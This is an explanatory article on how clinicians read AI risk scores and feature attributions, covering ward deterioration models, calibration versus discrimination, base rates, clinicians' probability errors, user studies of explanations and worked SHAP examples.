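# How clinicians read AI risk scores and feature attributions, and what user studies have found

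## What does a clinician see when a model predicts a patient's risk?

A clinical prediction model uses patient data like age, diagnoses, blood results, vital signs or an X-ray to estimate the likelihood of an outcome such as death, a heart attack or a return to hospital. Clinicians could work out the scores from early models by hand, by adding up points. Newer models run automatically inside the electronic health record, and in 2024 about seven in ten US hospitals reported using some. The clinician usually sees a risk score, a single number for one patient that is either an estimated probability of the outcome or an index derived from that probability. Software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision is called clinical decision support.

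Imagine a 71-year-old woman on a medical ward, two days into treatment for pneumonia. The nurse's patient list shows "risk of deterioration 32%" next to her name, in red because the hospital has set its alert threshold at 30%. When the nurse opens the chart, three contributing factors appear under the number: a breathing rate of 26 a minute, a rising need for oxygen, and a systolic blood pressure that fell to 98 overnight.

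### From the record to the number

"Deterioration" is a vague term, so a model's developers have to define it using events that a computer can find in the record. For eCARTv5, a ward model cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours. If the invented 32% risk uses this definition and is accurate, about 32 of every 100 patients who get that score will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

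Churpek and colleagues started with 901,491 past admissions with known outcomes in three Illinois health systems. They divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and paired the data at the start of each block with what happened during it. An algorithm then built a series of small decision trees from 97 inputs, each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' entries, the time of day and recent trends. The model computes a new score whenever a new observation enters the record. It uses the last recorded value when a current one is missing, but stops using a blood gas or lactate result after 24 hours.

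An eCARTv5 score is an index, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration. Algorithms like the one it uses can learn poorly when the outcome is rare, so the developers thinned the training data until half of the remaining examples ended in deterioration. They later transformed the model's output and scaled it to run from 0 to 100.

Hundreds of hospitals use a simpler formula, the Deterioration Index from the record-system vendor Epic. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a value within a fixed range. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), the index recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 31 measures from the record.

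With images, nobody has to choose the input features. A neural network receives the pixels of, say, a spine X-ray, and training on labelled examples adjusts its internal weights until its output separates fractured vertebrae from intact ones. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe this as a shift from features that people specify to representations that the network learns from nearly raw data. As on the ward, the output is a number that represents how likely the finding is.

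### From the number to an alert

A threshold is the cut-off at which the software acts on a score, for example by colouring it, sending a message or opening a window. People choose the threshold, and a higher one gives fewer false alarms but misses more patients. With the threshold at 93, eCARTv5 has a sensitivity of 51.8%, meaning it flags 51.8% of the scores that precede a deterioration. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 9.0% (counted here per score, since one patient gets many). Raising the threshold to 97 lifts the positive predictive value to 14.2% and lowers the sensitivity to 38.6%. Even then, about six in seven flagged scores are not followed by a deterioration within the day.

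At Stanford, Holdsworth and colleagues set the cut-off for the Epic index at 65, where sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%. They hid the score itself from clinicians because they judged that the model ranked patients too roughly to justify showing it, and they did not want a doctor to think that a flagged patient with a higher score was in more danger than one with a lower score. Clinicians saw a flag in the patient list, a banner on opening the chart, and a phone message when a patient first crossed the cut-off. The explanatory text gave a "1 in 5 chance" of needing a rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours.

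In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed German heart specialists a prototype that takes the opposite approach. It displays the risk of worsening heart failure as a percentage, classes it as low, moderate or high, and by default alerts the cardiologist when it exceeds 67%. The imagined ward screen is somewhere between the two designs.

### Ranking patients and getting the number right

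Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who go on to deteriorate than to patients who don't. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome.

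A model can rank patients reasonably well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 100 ward patients a risk of 32% and another 400 a risk of 4%. A day later, 8 of the 100 high scorers and 4 of the 400 low scorers have deteriorated. The AUC is 0.74 (counting ties as half), but the observed risks are 8% and 1%, a quarter of what the screen showed. Dividing every score by four would fix the calibration and leave the AUC at 0.74, since the order of the patients would not change. But if the alert threshold stayed at 30%, none of these patients would trigger an alert any more.

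The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it cannot be used to detect this fault, but researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Calibration*. Two British models of ten-year heart risk ranked patients almost equally well in a test on two million people, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham 206, so choosing the model with the slightly higher AUC would mean treating nearly twice as many men.

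Ward models have the same problem. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) ran Epic's index in eight Midwestern hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC across individual predictions was an acceptable 0.759, but it consistently overestimated risk.

Good calibration does not mean that most flagged patients will deteriorate. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of deaths in neurocritical care, reports acceptable calibration, with slight overprediction at the highest predicted risks. Nearly 70% of the patients the model classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. These findings are compatible because, among patients with a true risk of 30%, about seven in ten will not have the outcome.

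### What stands beside the score

The three factors under the 32% are a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has been trained to explain its prediction. The alternative is a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short decision tree. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations with clinicians and other users, and more than 80% used post-hoc methods. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians.

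Five kinds of display recur in these studies. The simplest gives a score without reasons, as a percentage or index, often with a colour or a label such as "high risk".

A chart made with SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory, has one bar for each input. The bar's direction or colour shows whether that input raised or lowered this patient's score, and its length shows by how much.

A heat map (also called a saliency map) lays colour over a scan or X-ray. The warmest patches cover the regions that most affected the prediction.

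Similar past cases appear in a small gallery or table, each with its known diagnosis or outcome, so the clinician can compare them with the current patient.

A written rationale is an argument for the prediction in ordinary prose, often set out step by step. On the ward screen, a clinician might read that a pneumonia patient's fast breathing and growing need for oxygen suggest that the lungs are failing.

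The term "post-hoc explanation" fits the rationale less well than it fits the bars or the heat map, because when a large language model writes a rationale, the same model usually makes the diagnosis too, without a separate explanation method.

### Understanding, trusting, following, deciding

People who ask whether an explanation "works" may mean any of four things. The first is whether the nurse understands the output, so that she could say which event the 32% refers to and over what period. The second is whether she trusts it, which researchers mostly find out by asking her. The third is whether she follows it, for instance by calling the doctor when she otherwise would not have. Where the answer is a number, some experiments measure how far she moves from her own first estimate towards the model's. The fourth is whether she makes better decisions with it, so that patients who need intensive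 care get there sooner and the others are not disturbed unnecessarily.

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the next. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports two experiments that recorded people's trust, preference and sense of understanding as well as their performance. These ratings did not predict performance on real decision tasks. Studies with clinicians have had similar results. Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Matthiesen and colleagues in which explanations of a model for dangerous heart rhythms raised clinicians' confidence but did not change their decisions. In a 2024 study by Gombolay and colleagues, clinicians judging neurological cases tended to do worse when they found the system more explainable.

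Many studies still stop at early questions about understanding, trust and usefulness, sometimes for good reason. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 heart specialists, including nurses, on these questions, and 12 of them ranked the SHAP chart first among three kinds of explanation. The prototype was not in use and its model was unfit for patients, so there were no treatment decisions to score. The ranking is evidence of what clinicians like to look at.

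Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose someone typed the woman's breathing rate as 26 when it was 16, and the 32% risk is largely due to that error. A nurse who calls the emergency team without counting the woman's breaths has over-relied on the model. Now suppose the 26 is correct and the woman is tiring, but the doctor remembers her looking well at breakfast and dismisses the alert as another false alarm. The doctor has under-relied on the model, and finds her in intensive care the next morning.

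Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, and expertise does not seem to prevent it. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* cites an experiment in which both experienced and inexperienced mammogram readers followed wrong advice from an AI system.

A percentage is harder to judge right or wrong than a diagnosis. If the woman recovers without incident, that alone does not make the 32% wrong, since most patients with a true risk of 32% will do the same. This is probably one reason many experiments use tasks with a checkable answer, such as whether a bone is fractured.

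### Against what?

Suppose a hospital shows half its nurses the full ward screen and the other half no score, and the nurses with the screen catch more deteriorating patients. The three factors may have helped, or the 32% alone may explain the improvement. Comparing "AI with explanation" against "no AI" cannot separate these possibilities. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study must show both groups the 32% and only one group the factors.

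An experiment on written rationales shows how much the choice matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. Others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a model from 2023, with little or no explanation, and others saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. (A further group got a list of five possible diagnoses.)

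| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with reasoning, against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Diagnosis alone, against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Diagnosis with reasoning, against diagnosis alone | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |

A study with only the groups in the top row would have estimated the benefit of the reasoning at 12.2 points. The fairer estimate is 7.2 points, with an interval that nearly includes zero.

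The 7.2 figure may overstate the benefit of seeing the model's reasoning. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got slightly better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues used a regression to account for whether the model was right, the advantage remained. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or equally wrong for every group, though that filter also removes the cases where the model's help differed most.

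In a 2025 experiment by Hur and colleagues, which Gambetti and colleagues summarise, 63 clinicians saw a model's forecasts of how much blood a chest-surgery patient would need. The forecasts came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with both the chart and a clinical explanation. The model and its predictions were the same in every format, so any difference in clinicians' responses between formats comes from the display.

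Hospital evaluations rarely isolate the effect of the model. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) assessed the Stanford system, which alerted the nurse and physician together and prompted them to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers state that they evaluated the model, the alert and the teamwork as one package, and that they cannot tell from the results which part made the difference.

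## Why is a single risk score hard to interpret and act on?

To use the 32% next to the woman's name, the nurse has to know which event it refers to, how soon it might happen, and in what kind of patients 32 out of 100 have that event. She also needs some idea of how far off the figure could be, what treatment it assumes, and what she should do about it. The number alone includes none of this information, and although a hospital may have some of it in a vendor's document, for most models nobody supplies the uncertainty.

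### Which event, how soon, and among whom

Two deterioration models could give the woman different risks and both be right, because they predict different outcomes. eCARTv5 predicts death or transfer to intensive care. The Epic Deterioration Index, as Gallo and colleagues describe it, also covers cardiac arrest and calls to the rapid response team, the emergency staff who come to a failing patient's bedside. Staff decide when to call that team, so a ward where nurses call early will record more "deteriorations" than a ward where they wait, even if the patients are equally ill.

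A risk score can also mislead a doctor who forgets which outcome and time period it covers. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows the output of CRASH, an online calculator for head injuries, for an invented 54-year-old man. His risk of an "unfavourable outcome" within six months, which includes severe disability as well as death, is 59%. CRASH estimates his risk of dying within 14 days separately. A doctor who remembered only the 59% could easily tell the family that he will probably die.

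QRISK3, the heart-risk score that British general practitioners use, is defined much more fully. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, define it as the risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, for people aged 25 to 84 in England who did not have it and were not on a statin at the start. They built the score on data from 7.89 million patients and tested it on another 2.67 million. Even so, the score reflects an average across more than a thousand practices. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* (2019) found that many patients' QRISK3 risks changed substantially once the analysis allowed for differences between practices, so two people with identical records in different towns get the same score even though their risks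 may well differ.

### Numbers that look like percentages

Like an eCARTv5 score, Epic's End of Life Care Index runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. It ranks patients by their risk of dying within a year. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) reports that Epic does not intend it as a calibrated probability. In the general adult population used to develop the model, about 1.5% of people died within a year, compared with 25% of those who scored 45 or more. Among the 1,283 Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer in the study, the rates were 23% overall and 38% for those who scored 45 or more.

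People can also mistake a percentile for a risk. A patient at the 90th percentile has a higher score than 90% of some comparison group, but may still have a small risk. If 20 out of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate in a day, the average risk among the 100 patients with the highest scores would be only 20%, even if that group included all 20 who deteriorate.

### How a good model produces mostly false alerts

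Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly stays silent for 90% of the patients who don't deteriorate. Most people would call this a good alert. Its positive predictive value depends heavily on how common deterioration is among the patients it watches:

| Out of 1,000 patients | If 2% deteriorate | If 20% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 20 | 200 |
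| True alerts (80% of these) | 16 | 160 |
| Patients who do not deteriorate | 980 | 800 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 16 of 114, or 14% | 160 of 240, or 67% |

The model is the same in both columns. When few patients deteriorate, the 10% error rate applies to a very large healthy group, and the false alerts swamp the true ones. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

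positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of patients who have the outcome, and it affects how often a positive result is right. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example that the German public health institute used to explain rapid Covid tests. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a positive result was right 2% of the time when 5 in 10,000 people were infected, and 82% of the time when 1 in 10 were.

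Sensitivity and specificity often change along with the base rate. In the general population, a score of 45 or more on the End of Life Care Index was associated with an increase in the risk of death from 1.5% to 25%, which multiplies the odds by about 22. If a high score had multiplied the odds by the same amount among the Stanford cancer patients, about 87% of those flagged would have died within the year. Only 38% did, because a high score only doubled the odds in this group. One likely reason is that the index does not use cancer stage, which hospitals often fail to record in a form a model can read. A hospital therefore has to measure its own positive predictive value, because it cannot calculate it from a vendor's figures and the local base rate.

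### How well clinicians judge probabilities

A calibrated percentage already combines the base rate with the patient's findings. With an alert or an index, clinicians have to do this calculation themselves, and most do it badly.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, about half of them doctors still in training. Each read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had worked out the correct ranges from published evidence. The practitioners' median estimates were far too high:

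| Case | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: practitioners | After a positive test: evidence | After a positive test: practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

Most of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the test. Morgan and colleagues calculated how much each practitioner's estimate changed after a result. For the urine culture, the typical change in the odds matched the evidence, but the practitioners had started from 20% when they should have started from 1% or less. For mammograms and heart stress tests, they also gave a positive result too much weight.

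These errors would affect treatment. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have given antibiotics for pneumonia. That could be reasonable for a doctor who would rather overtreat than miss an infection. Many respondents also worked in academic hospitals, where patients are sicker and a higher starting estimate may be right.

A fifth question supplied all the numbers, so neither excuse applies to it. It asked how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people, if the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine".

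Newer studies have found much the same. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) interviewed 414 family doctors in Istanbul about six conditions. The doctors' median estimates were too high for all six conditions. After a positive smear test, they put the chance of cervical cancer at 50%, compared with an evidence-based figure of 0.14%. On the question that supplied the numbers, they too answered 95%.

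Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind to 30 German physicians and 56 psychology and medical students, and asked how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, and participants were often confident in their wrong answers. The physicians did not do statistically significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior doctors did better than residents, but this is only weak evidence that experience helps, because one group had 19 people and the other had 11.

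Nobody in these studies saw a risk score from a model, so we can only infer how far the results apply to such scores. A doctor who believes that a typical patient with a cough and fever has an 80% chance of pneumonia will probably find a calibrated score of 35% implausibly low, and may dismiss it. But doctors' estimates before testing were closest to the evidence for heart disease, one of the few conditions with well-known risk calculators. Morgan and colleagues suggest that using these calculators may have improved doctors' sense of the probabilities.

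### Words, percentages and counts

Many displays add a label such as "high risk" to the score, and many clinicians prefer words to numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a 2021 review, cites a survey in which about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when they discussed screening tests with patients.

People attach very different numbers to the same word. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review from October 2026, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its frequency at 34% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8%. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. Even among people who had read a number, no more than half could give the correct probability afterwards in the studies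 behind *Words or numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis.

Experts also disagree about what words for risk mean in their own field. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters what "likely" means for the triggering of an avalanche. Ten of them put it at 50% or less, including one who said 8 slopes in 100, possibly because forecasters already consider a 10% chance of an avalanche high. "High risk" probably works the same way on a ward, where a 10% chance of death within a day is very high even though most such patients survive the day.

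Counts seem to work better than words or percentages. The table of alerts used natural frequencies, which express a probability as a number of people out of a whole group. Of 1,000 patients, 20 deteriorate. Of those 20, 16 trigger an alert, as do 98 of the other 980. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare the 16 correct alerts with the total of 114.

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 final-year medical students in 2015 and 2016. About a third solved a problem stated in probabilities, and 68% solved one stated in natural frequencies. After an hour's training, the figures rose to 64% and 89%. The probability problem was about poisonous mushrooms and the natural-frequency problem was about a choir, so the gap may be partly because the choir problem was easier. But Feufel and colleagues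 also cite a meta-analysis of 35 articles that found a benefit from natural frequencies without any training. Natural frequencies may work less well for a series of tests than for a single test. This concern led Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, to try odds as an alternative.

The woman's 32% can be put the same way, as 32 of every 100 patients with this score.

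### The same patient, a different model

The 32% describes all patients with this score, including those who are unlike her in other ways. Calibration is a property of groups, so calibrated risk estimates can still differ widely for one person.

Two perfectly calibrated models with the same AUC can give the same patient different risks. Suppose, for example, that among 400 invented patients, 100 have both diabetes and kidney disease, 100 have only diabetes, 100 have only kidney disease, and 100 have neither. In these groups, 30, 20, 20 and 10 patients die, respectively. A model that uses only diabetes status gives patients with diabetes a risk of 25% and everyone else 15%. A model that uses only kidney disease status gives the same two risks to patients with and without kidney disease. A man with diabetes and healthy kidneys therefore gets 25% from the first model and 15% from the second,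 while a model that used both facts would give him 20%.

Models with the same inputs can also give a patient different risks, because each is built from a particular sample of patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured this variation. They built a model with eight inputs from the records of 40,830 people with heart attacks, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They then rebuilt it from scratch 500 times, each time using a new sample of the same size drawn at random from those records, in which the same patient could appear more than once. A patient whose risk was 20% in the original model had a risk between 15% and 25% in the rebuilt models.

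They also ran the exercise on only 500 of the patients, 35 of whom had died. This time, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% could get anything from about 0% to 80% from the rebuilt models. The AUC did not reveal this variation, because it only summarises how a model ranks all the patients. It was 0.82 for the model built on 500 patients, slightly better than the 0.80 for the model built on the larger sample, and it hardly changed when they rebuilt the model.

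Riley and Collins (2023) showed in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* that instability this severe usually leads to poor calibration in new patients as well. Good calibration in a large new dataset is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it cannot guarantee that a particular patient's score is reliable.

The choice of model can also change a patient's score. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, compared five kinds of model using the same six inputs from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84. One patient's risk was 3% according to a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and 37% according to a neural network. Some of that gap comes from miscalibration in the forest. But three models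 that each had an AUC of 0.84 still gave another patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the 2% cut-off for suspecting a clot.

Uncertainty about a patient's risk matters more when the plausible range crosses the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of British doctors, who consider a statin when a patient's ten-year heart risk reaches 10%. If the patient's plausible range is 30% to 95%, the doctor would offer the statin anywhere in that range, so the uncertainty doesn't change the decision. A range of 5% to 30% is narrower but worse, because the right decision changes at 10%.

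CRASH shows a range of 48% to 69% around its 59% estimate, but most tools don't show a range. Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should always calculate one, partly because it can reveal groups for whom a model has too little data. They cite a model of emergency care during chemotherapy whose estimates were less certain for Black patients than for others. They are more cautious about showing ranges to patients, because any risk estimate already leaves open whether this person will have the event, and a second layer of uncertainty may confuse or frighten people. Members of a patient group for a rare bone cancer mostly wanted the range anyway, and one said that providing it on request was "ethically mandatory".

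Researchers are also trying to reduce the spread in individual predictions during training. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), for example, builds resampling into the training process. But a narrow range accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from limited data. QRISK3 was developed with data from millions of patients, so resampling would barely change its estimates, but differences between general practices changed them considerably.

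### Risk under usual care

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

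In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would have sent home patients whose risk was low because they were treated in hospital.

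Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided against using them on patients because, although it could have corrected the asthma error, it could not tell what similar errors the networks might contain. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but anyone could see its weight on asthma and change it.

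Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause for these two conditions, since such patients may get care earlier and more aggressively.

Whether this model is wrong depends on its use. In a 2022 talk, Caruana called it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. A doctor deciding on treatment needs the risk with the treatment and the risk without it, but a model trained on ordinary records estimates only the risk under whatever mixture of care similar patients received.

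So a low score is no reason to withhold treatment. If 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die without it (invented figures), the model shows 5%, but sending them home because of that score would raise their risk to 20%. The woman's 32% is likewise her risk if she gets the same care as earlier patients like her, including nurses' checks and doctors' changes to antibiotics.

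Effective alerts can also distort the records used to evaluate and train models. If the nurse responds to the 32% and the woman recovers, the records show a patient with worrying signs who did not deteriorate. With enough such cases, a good model appears to overestimate risk, and a new model trained on those records would underestimate the danger of her signs. Testing a model without showing clinicians its scores, as Byrd and colleagues did with Epic's index, avoids this problem.

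### From a risk to an action

Even a perfect risk estimate is not enough to decide whether to act, because the decision also depends on the benefits and harms of acting. Suppose that acting brings a benefit B if the patient would otherwise have had the event, and does harm H if not. If the risk is p, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H ÷ (H + B). The 2% cut-off for leg clots makes sense if missing a clot is about 49 times as bad as investigating a healthy leg. A 10% cut-off would make sense if it were about 9 times as bad.

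The right threshold therefore differs between actions. A 32% risk of deterioration easily justifies counting the woman's breaths again, but may not justify an intensive care bed. The threshold also differs between patients. Riley and colleagues imagine two men who each have an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with a range that reaches 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests.

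The benefit B also varies between patients, and the score does not include it. For example, intensive care might lower one patient's risk of death from 40% to 38% and another's from 15% to 5%. The score ranks the first patient higher, but the second would gain five times as much from intensive care.

Clinicians may struggle to work out how many patients a treatment would help, even when they are given the treatment effect. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (2024), dentists read about a treatment that cut the risk of losing several teeth by 25%, from a starting risk of 4%, which spares 1 patient in 100. Many of the dentists who saw the benefit as a percentage thought the treatment would spare 25 in 100, and most of those who saw absolute numbers also got it wrong.

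### The case for a single number

Single scores still have advantages. A nurse with many patients can read a score in a second and sort a list by it. Researchers can compare thousands of past scores with what happened, measure calibration and AUC, and find out whether a model overestimates risk. That is much harder to do with a paragraph of advice or a doctor's unrecorded hunch. The surveys by Morgan and by Ataç and their colleagues also suggest that, without even an imperfect score, clinicians would often rely on their own estimates that are several times too high.

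A score can also be useful when nobody interprets it closely. At Stanford, staff did not have to decide what a score of 65 on the Epic index meant, because the hospital had already decided that an alert at that cut-off would prompt a staff meeting. Only about one in five alerts was right, but Gallo and colleagues estimate that, for patients near the cut-off, the alert and meeting together reduced rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Deaths did not fall significantly.

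The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, is easier to read because it gives points for abnormal vital signs, which a nurse can add up by hand. The woman on the ward would get 3 points for a breathing rate of 26, 2 for being on oxygen and 2 for a systolic pressure of 98. If her other signs are normal, her total is 7, the level at which the guidance calls for an emergency response.

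People are unlikely to mistake a 7 for a probability, and the points come with a recommended response. The nurse can also see which measurements added points. If a breathing rate of 26 is a typing error for 16, she can find the 3 points it added, count the breaths herself and correct the total to 4, which does not call for an emergency response. She could not check Epic's index this way because the company has not published the details of its structure and parameters, as *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* points out.

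## What does a feature attribution say about a patient, and what does it leave out?

The points in NEWS are easy to trace because they are the whole model. A model built from hundreds of small decision trees has no such points, and a feature attribution is meant to compensate by giving each input a share of one prediction. The three factors under the woman's 32% are the inputs with the largest shares.

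An attribution's faithfulness is how correctly it describes what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to the reader. It can have either quality without the other. Fast breathing is a plausible reason for a high deterioration score whether or not the model made much use of it, so a nurse can't judge faithfulness by asking whether the reasons make medical sense.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

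SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payment. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as another patient or the average patient, then switches the inputs to this patient's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the model's output. The size of a change can depend on which inputs were switched earlier, so an input's share is its average change over every possible order.

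In symbols, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the others are at the baseline. The second bracket is the change in output when input i is also switched from the baseline to the patient's value. The first is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

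Suppose an invented model uses only two facts, fever and raised lactate (a blood result that often rises in severe infection):

| | Normal lactate | Raised lactate |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 5% | 15% |
| Fever | 10% | 60% |

Suppose a patient has both fever and raised lactate, and the baseline is a patient with neither. If fever comes first, it raises the risk by 5 points, from 5% to 10%. If it comes second, it raises the risk by 45 points, from 15% to 60%. Its share is the average, 25 points. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The baseline of 5 plus 25 plus 30 gives the patient's risk of 60%.

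Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. These properties are good reasons to divide a prediction this way, but a clinician can't learn from them what a share of 25 points means for the patient.

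### What the 25 points mean

They mean little without the baseline. Now compare the same patient with someone who has a fever and normal lactate. Both have a fever, so switching it changes nothing and its share is 0. Lactate takes the risk from 10% to 60% and gets all 50 points. Most SHAP charts use an average over many patients, so suppose the baseline is a ward of 100 people, of whom 60 have neither sign, 20 have only a fever, 10 have only raised lactate and 10 have both:

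| Baseline | Baseline risk | Share of fever | Share of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with neither | 5% | 25 | 30 |
| Patient with fever only | 10% | 0 | 50 |
| Patient with raised lactate only | 15% | 45 | 0 |
| Average of the 100 ward patients | 12.5% | 19.5 | 28 |

Each row adds up to 60%, and each is correct. The patient and the model are the same throughout, but fever contributes from 0 to 45 points depending on the baseline. A doctor who asks why this patient is at higher risk than the feverish man in the next bed needs the second row. A chart that compares her with the whole ward wouldn't show this. The list under the woman's 32% doesn't include a baseline.

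The shares also don't show how the two signs interact. If their effects just added up, a patient with both would have a risk of 5 + 5 + 10 = 20%. The other 40 points appear only when fever and raised lactate occur together, which is probably the most useful thing a doctor could learn from this model. The Shapley rule splits those 40 points equally, so the chart shows two separate bars, 5 + 20 = 25 points for fever and 10 + 20 = 30 for lactate.

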